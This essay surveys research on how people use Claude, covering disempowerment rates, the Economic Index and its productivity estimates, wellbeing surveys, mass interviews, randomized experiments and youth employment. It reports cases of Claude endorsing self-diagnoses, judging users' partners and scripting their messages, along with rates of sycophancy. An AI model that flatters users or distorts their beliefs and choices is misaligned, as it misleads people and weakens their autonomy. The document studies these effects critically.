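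| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Rate | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's self-diagnosis without caveats | 1 in 1,300 | about 770 |
| Distorted value judgments | Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" and says what to prioritise | 1 in 2,100 | about 480 |
| Distorted actions | Claude scripts a user's romantic messages word for word | 1 in 6,000 | about 170 |

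The last column is one million divided by the second number in the rate, so a rate of 1 in 1,300 becomes 1,000,000 / 1,300 ≈ 770. Mild cases of each type were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

Rare events are hard to count with an imperfect judge. If Opus 4.5 wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would add about 500 cases per million. Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against human labels, but the severe rates are still better read as orders of magnitude than exact counts.

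The differences between topics are too large for such errors to explain. In Anthropic's summary of the study, about 9.5% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had disempowerment potential, compared with about 5.6% for health and close to zero for software development. The 9.5% figure must include cases below the severe level. Severe potential was also more common when the user seemed vulnerable, attached to Claude or dependent on it. Users usually asked for the verdict or the script themselves, and Claude provided it.

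Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's judgments or scripts, and some wrote that they regretted it. But users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs rated the conversations favourably, perhaps because they still held those beliefs.

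Training on human ratings, as RLHF does, risks encouraging disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues found that even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering one.

The researchers use the word "potential" because they saw single conversations and not what came of them. They could not tell whether a partner was manipulative, what the user valued, or, in most cases, what the user did next. The rates could overstate actual harm, since many flagged conversations may have done none. They could also understate it, since harm could build up over months of mild conversations, none of which would count as severe.

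Moderate and severe potential became more common in conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal matters, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### One conversation in the Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index uses the same system to study work. For example, someone might paste a faulty billing program into Claude.ai and ask for a fix, run the new version, paste back the error message, and get a version that works.

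Claude first matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. This conversation belongs under modifying software to correct errors, which was the most common task in November 2025 and made up 6% of use on Claude.ai.

Claude then labels how the user worked as either automation or augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task, either in one go or by passing back results as this user did. In augmentation, the user works with Claude by learning from it, refining something together or asking it to check their own work. The billing conversation therefore counts as automation, but it would have counted as augmentation if the user had debated the program's design with Claude.

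Anthropic's January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*, added five measures, all estimated by Claude. The right-hand column gives the averages for software development requests.

| Measure | What Claude estimates | Software development |
|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Time needed without AI, and with it | 3.3 hours; about 15 minutes |
| Skill | Years of education needed to understand the prompt | 13.8 |
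| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal | 64% work |
| Autonomy | How much Claude decides, from 1 to 5 | about 3.5 |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | 61% |

The system then adds the conversation to the totals. It withholds any figure, such as the count for one task in one country, that is based on fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than 5 accounts.

### What the 2026 reports found

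The January report covered a million conversations on Claude.ai and a million records from the API, the interface developers use to build Claude into their own software. Programming and related tasks made up about a third of the conversations and nearly half of the API records. Use per person was about 0.7% higher in countries where income per person was 1% higher. Across all the reports so far, in 49% of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the occupation's tasks.

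On Claude.ai, augmentation was more common than automation in January 2025 (56% to 41%), slightly less common in August (about 47% to 49%), and more common again in November (52% to 45%).

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March report, shows that by February 2026 use had become less concentrated in the most common tasks. The top ten made up 19% of conversations, down from 24% three months earlier. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of school holidays.

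People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was still about 4 points after Anthropic accounted for the task, the model, the country and other differences. These longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better. But people who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude, and the data don't include them.

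For the June report, Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and began to record what each conversation produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%. Personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

People also delegated more in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude does programming and other tasks largely by itself. Half of the chats that produced a blog post or article took 13 or more rounds, while the typical Claude Code session for the same purpose had a single human prompt. The same report introduced a user survey, which belongs with the studies of people and workplaces.

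### From minutes saved to economic growth

Anthropic has used these data to estimate how much widespread use of AI could raise US labour productivity. In essence, the calculation adds up the time savings on each task:

gain = Σ wᵢ × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

where aᵢ is the time task i takes without AI, bᵢ is the time with AI, and wᵢ is the task's share of wages in the economy. For the average software request, the logarithm is ln(3.3 hours / 0.25 hours), or about 2.6. Anthropic assumes that the total gain arrives over ten years, together with the extra investment that higher productivity would bring. The result is 1.8 percentage points of additional growth a year.

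This estimate treats every attempt as a success. To correct for failures, Anthropic multiplied each task's time saving by its success rate, which reduces the software figure from 2.6 to about 1.6. The overall estimate fell to 1.2 points a year on data from Claude.ai and 1.0 on data from the API. The correction is probably too small, because it counts a failed attempt as saving nothing, when someone may lose time finding the mistake and redoing the work.

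Bottlenecks could reduce the gain further. A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends the same hours in the classroom. When Anthropic assumed that workers cannot easily substitute one task for another, the estimates corrected for failures fell to 0.8 and 0.6 points. The uncorrected estimates rose to between 2.2 and 2.6 points when it assumed that workers can easily shift towards the tasks AI speeds up most.

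The estimate depends even more on which tasks are counted. The calculation includes only tasks that appear at least 200 times in a million conversations and assumes no gain on the rest. Anthropic chose that cut-off because it reproduced the 1.8 points from an earlier, smaller sample. With a cut-off of 15, the estimate would be about 5 points a year. The formula helps show how much failures and bottlenecks matter, but the 1.8-point estimate is a weak forecast.

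### How reliable are the labels?

Every measure depends on Claude's reading of a transcript, and success is the hardest to judge from a transcript alone. If Claude gives a wrong registration deadline and the user thanks it, nothing in the conversation shows the mistake. Anthropic compared the new measures with a human researcher's ratings of a small set of conversations that users had shared as feedback, and describes the measures as directionally accurate rather than exact.

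In a stricter check of the time estimates, METR compared Claude's estimates with the times developers had actually taken in an earlier study, and Anthropic reports that the two correlated. Correlation is enough for ranking tasks by length, but it does not rule out a consistent error. If Claude doubled every estimate of the time needed without AI, the correlation would stay the same while every calculated speedup doubled.

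Changes in the classifier make trends harder to interpret. Between August and November 2025, when augmentation regained its lead, Anthropic also switched the labelling model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. It had found that such switches have a modest effect, but a 5-point shift is small enough that the switch could have contributed to it. New product features also appeared in those months, so the cause is unclear.

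Users also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's trend line falls to 50% success at tasks that would take a person about 19 hours. METR's software benchmark put that point at 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5. People avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail and correct it as they work, so the higher figure describes people and the model working together.

Finally, the data come from one company's customers. Microsoft's research on AI use also found that use for school is more common in poorer countries and use for leisure in richer ones, so that pattern is probably not peculiar to Claude, though the exact shares may be. Tamkin and colleagues ran the same analysis on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Coding was again common, but many users wanted prompts for image generators, which was not among the main uses of Claude.

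### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, which reports the results of a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies. Anthropic ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

A Stanford lab found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. An Oxford group found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and that they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. These findings do not show whether Claude's behavior affected the users' or the reverse. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

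The groups chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome answers. Under their contracts, Anthropic could review the research only for privacy, confidential information, details that could help people break its rules, and accuracy. Anthropic also released the results it had given the groups, so others can check the analysis.

The company still selected three groups it already knew, paid for the runs and decided which results to hand over. It also removed or edited clusters covering about 3% to 4% of the conversations in each study. It says it did this mostly to avoid publicising ways around its safeguards.

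No outsider could read the conversations, which protects users but makes errors in the labels hard to catch. The groups had to test their questions on WildChat, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude, and the Oxford group could not check this against the conversations.

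## Studies of people and workplaces: surveys, interviews and experiments

A conversation record doesn't show what happens afterwards. It may show that Claude drafted a resignation letter, but not whether the user sent it or how they felt about it a year later. For the same reason, Sharma and colleagues could measure only the potential for disempowerment. The records also don't show what people would have done without Claude, or whether their employer has stopped hiring. To learn these things, researchers have to ask people, follow them over time, or run an experiment.

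### Wellbeing and how people use AI

In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users about their lives, and 624 of them answered again in September. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) matches the answers to records of how each person used Claude. Participants rated their life satisfaction, their relationships, how capable they felt, and their self-knowledge, such as knowing why they hold their opinions. About 70% said that life was going well or very well, similar to the general public.

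On Claude.ai, the amount of use had almost no relationship with any of the four ratings. The ratings were more clearly related to intentionality, the study's term for using AI by choice and under one's own control rather than out of habit.

| Rating | Correlation with intentionality | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | 13% |
| Relationships | 0.29 | 8% |
| Capability | 0.21 | 4% |
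| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 3% |

The last column is the square of the correlation, which is the share of the differences between people on one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for. Even the link with self-knowledge leaves 87% of the variation unexplained. Some people also give high ratings to everything, which produces correlations by itself. When the researchers allowed for this, the links with self-knowledge and relationships held up and the other two weakened, according to *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an account on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

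The comparison between how people use AI and how much they use it is a little unfair, because two measurement problems make intentionality look more important than amount of use. Intentionality and wellbeing come from the same questionnaire, so a good mood on the day could raise both. The amount of use comes from Anthropic's logs, which a respondent's mood in March can't distort but which miss any time spent with ChatGPT or Gemini.

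The correlations also don't show that deliberate use makes people feel better. Anthropic suggests that people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel disconnected may open a chatbot when they could have asked a friend. In both cases, wellbeing would affect how people use AI. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a Harvard-led study in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to have at least moderate depression. That finding has the same weakness, since depressed people may turn to AI more often.

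Capability was the only rating that fell significantly between March and September, from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Among 18- to 24-year-olds it fell by 0.27, as if about one in four of them had lowered every answer by a point. Young adults were also the least intentional users, averaging 3.54 against 4.50 for people aged 65 and over. A quarter of the young adults interviewed about their skills said at least one had deteriorated, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over.

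Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the fall. Many young people start a course or a new job in September, and it would be normal to feel less capable in the first weeks. A comparison group of young people who don't use Claude would have helped settle this, but the study had none.

Only 28% of the original participants answered the second survey. The fall in capability comes from comparing the same 624 people at two dates, so a change in who answered did not cause it. But the people who dropped out may have fared better or worse than those who stayed. Anthropic also wrote its own questions. In a quote that Faisal takes from Al Jazeera, Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, said that it would have been fairly easy to use validated measures instead.

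The study is more persuasive where it combines survey answers with usage records to find something neither could show alone. For example, the survey recorded people's gender, and the records showed how often Claude was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. In the spring, clear sycophancy appeared in 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's. Much of the difference was because women and men tended to use Claude for different things. When the researchers accounted for the type of conversation, the gap per user shrank from 6.1 to 2.3 percentage points. By September the rates had fallen to 1% and 0.5%, and Anthropic thinks its work to reduce sycophancy may have contributed.

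### The 81,000 interviews

A questionnaire only collects answers to the questions its writers thought of. Interviews are more flexible, but interviewing thousands of people is slow and expensive. Anthropic therefore built Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that asks a set list of questions and adapts its follow-ups to the replies. After a trial with 1,250 professionals, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part during one week in December 2025.

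Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published the following March, draws on 80,508 interviews in 70 languages. Claude sorted each person's main hope into a single category. The most common was doing better work (18.8%), followed by personal transformation (13.7%) and help with managing daily life (13.5%). Follow-up questions often changed the answer, and some people who first talked about productivity turned out to want more time with their families. A person's fears could fall into several categories, and the most common were unreliable answers (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%), and loss of human autonomy (21.9%).

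The same person often expressed both hope and fear. An Israeli lawyer who saved time by having AI review contracts was afraid of losing the ability to read them unaided. A South Korean user had talked to Claude instead of a friend during a strained period, and lost the friend. A single credible account like these is enough to give researchers a specific possibility to investigate.

The 80,508 people Anthropic interviewed were Claude users who volunteered, so the percentages may not represent all users or the public. If Anthropic had chosen that many people at random from the public, the margin of error on the 18.8% would be about 0.3 percentage points, but a larger sample of volunteers doesn't correct for who volunteers. Suppose that 10% of all users held a certain hope, and that this hope made them twice as likely to accept the invitation. They would then make up 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%,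 of the interviews, however many interviews there were.

The wording and setting may also have made answers more hopeful. ThePrint notes that the interviewer asked about positive visions first and was made by Anthropic, which ran the study. Anthropic acknowledged both limitations. Eighty-one percent of participants said AI had already taken a step towards what they hoped for, but this figure excludes anyone who tried Claude, found it unhelpful and closed their account.

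### What random assignment adds

Surveys and interviews can't show what would have happened to the same people without AI, but experiments that randomly assign who uses it come closer. Because chance decides who is in each group, the groups should be alike on average in age, mood, ambition and everything else, so a later difference between them is either an effect of AI or luck. Statistical tests estimate how likely luck alone would be to produce a difference at least that large.

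This method suits the study of learning because people are poor judges of their own skills. In the wellbeing study, 80% of the 535 people interviewed about their abilities said they had improved a skill or gained a new one. But 69% of the new skills they described involved relying on AI, so it is unclear how much they could do without it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an Anthropic study, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how AI assistance affects learning. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group without it. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

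Within the AI group, people who mainly asked the assistant to explain concepts did well on the quiz, while people who handed over the coding did badly. Asking for explanations may protect learning, but Shen and Tamkin only assigned whether people had the assistant, not how they used it. The programmers who asked for explanations may have been more motivated or more able to begin with, so this part of the result is a correlation, like the link between intentionality and wellbeing. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the gap would close after a month of practice.

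Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. After two weeks, the fourteen-day group was less lonely than the one-day group (an estimated effect of −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The fourteen-day group was still less lonely two weeks after going back to AI (−0.16, p = 0.02).

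Most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not company. They reported that without it they asked other people for help, and the small conversations that followed may explain the difference. In Anthropic's wellbeing study, 7% of the people interviewed about relationships said they had begun asking AI instead of another person.

The two studies can both be right, although they seem to disagree because Anthropic found no link between how much people used AI and how they rated their relationships. If sociable people with busy jobs use AI more, their good relationships could hide a small harmful effect in the correlation. The experiment avoids that problem by assigning people at random. But everyone in it knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight, and people who expect a break from technology to do them good may report that it did. With p-values of 0.02 and 0.03,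 the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it heavily.

### What workers and companies report

Nobody can randomly assign AI to a whole labour market, so research on jobs depends more on surveys, interviews and employment records. Anthropic launched the Economic Index Survey in April 2026 and linked about 9,700 people's answers to samples of their Claude sessions. Over a third of these respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year.

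In a survey linked to usage records, people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. Yet Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that interviewees who described the largest gains in speed worried more about losing their jobs. The two studies covered different groups, and delegation was measured from usage records, while speed was self-reported. Early-career workers were more worried in both studies. Neither sample resembles the workforce. About 30% of the people in the linked survey worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees.

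For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic held 66 interviews with business leaders at 58 American companies that use Claude, from start-ups to trucking firms. According to Neely's summary, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reduction came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from leaving posts empty when people resigned.

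One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it introduced an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks largely by itself. Another decided it no longer needed junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that contractors, especially those abroad, were affected first. A count of domestic layoffs would not include them.

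Anthropic picked the 58 companies for variety, so the two-thirds figure applies only to them. All were paying customers, so the sample leaves out firms that tried AI and gave it up. The link to AI is also the managers' own explanation, and a manager may prefer to credit new technology for a hiring freeze that was due more to weak sales. Even if every account is accurate, a company that grows without adding staff may be taking business from a rival that then lays people off, and interviews at the growing company would miss those layoffs.

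Anthropic has also studied its own employees. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the AI agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. Human attention became the bottleneck, as even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

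Junior staff fell from 27% of the company's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of all its technical staff, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The company had tripled in size over the past year. If its technical staff also tripled, the number of junior employees would have doubled, for example from 21 out of 100 to 42 out of 300. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning team managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

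The company is unusual because it builds the AI tools and its staff use them more than almost anyone. As a fast-growing AI laboratory, it can also attract experienced engineers whom most firms could not, which would reduce its share of junior hires even without AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a Guardian report in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing ahead of an expected stock market listing. A report that the company's product can do the work of junior staff also helps to promote that product. The study is best read as an early case of what can happen inside a company that uses AI very heavily.

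### Measuring exposure and youth employment

National statistics cover everyone, but they rarely record whether a worker's employer uses AI. Economists therefore compare occupations by their exposure to AI, which they can measure in several ways. Theoretical exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do in principle. Reported exposure is workers' estimate of what AI could do, as in the Economic Index Survey. Observed exposure, developed by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory at Anthropic, combines theoretical exposure with records of actual use, and gives more weight to work-related use and to tasks that people hand over to AI completely.

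A hypothetical occupation has four equally time-consuming tasks, three of which a model could do. Its theoretical exposure is 3/4, or 75%. Workers hand one of those three tasks to Claude and work with Claude on another. If working together counts half as much as handing over, observed exposure is (1 + 0.5)/4, or 37.5%. Theoretical exposure can be high even when hardly anybody in an occupation uses AI. Observed exposure avoids this problem, but Anthropic's version depends on how Claude's customers use it.

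Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but they found signs that companies had slowed their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into exposed occupations. TechInformed calls this evidence tentative, and the estimated 14% fall was barely statistically significant. Unemployment figures could easily miss such a change because, as HR Dive notes from the paper, young people who fail to find a first job often have no occupation on record and may leave the labour force instead of counting as unemployed.

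Using US payroll data, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found a larger effect in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026). Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Decoder reported an earlier Stanford figure of 13%. Such a gap can reflect growth in the comparison jobs as well as losses in the exposed ones, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. For example, if employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 90 while employment in comparison jobs rose from 100 to 111, the gap would be 19%, and more than half of it would come from the growth in comparison jobs.

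The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. These two findings are consistent. If a company normally replaces 10% of its staff each year and a fifth of the recruits are young, halving youth recruitment reduces headcount by only 1% a year. A Danish study of 25,000 workers, also cited by The Decoder, found no measurable change in pay or hours, but the pay of people who already have jobs would not show effects on people whom companies never hired.

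Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring in Canada. Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general slowdown. Slowdowns tend to hurt young people first because companies can stop recruiting more easily than they can dismiss staff.

Late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, is an awkward starting point for all these studies because interest rates were rising steeply and technology companies were about to reverse the rapid hiring of the pandemic years. Software jobs are both highly exposed to AI and sensitive to the cost of borrowing, so either AI or higher interest rates could cause much the same fall in employment. The earlier Stanford analysis partly addressed this by controlling for shocks that hit a whole company at once. It could not remove the effect of a shock that hits junior programmers harder than other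 staff in the same company, as a cut in spending on new software might.
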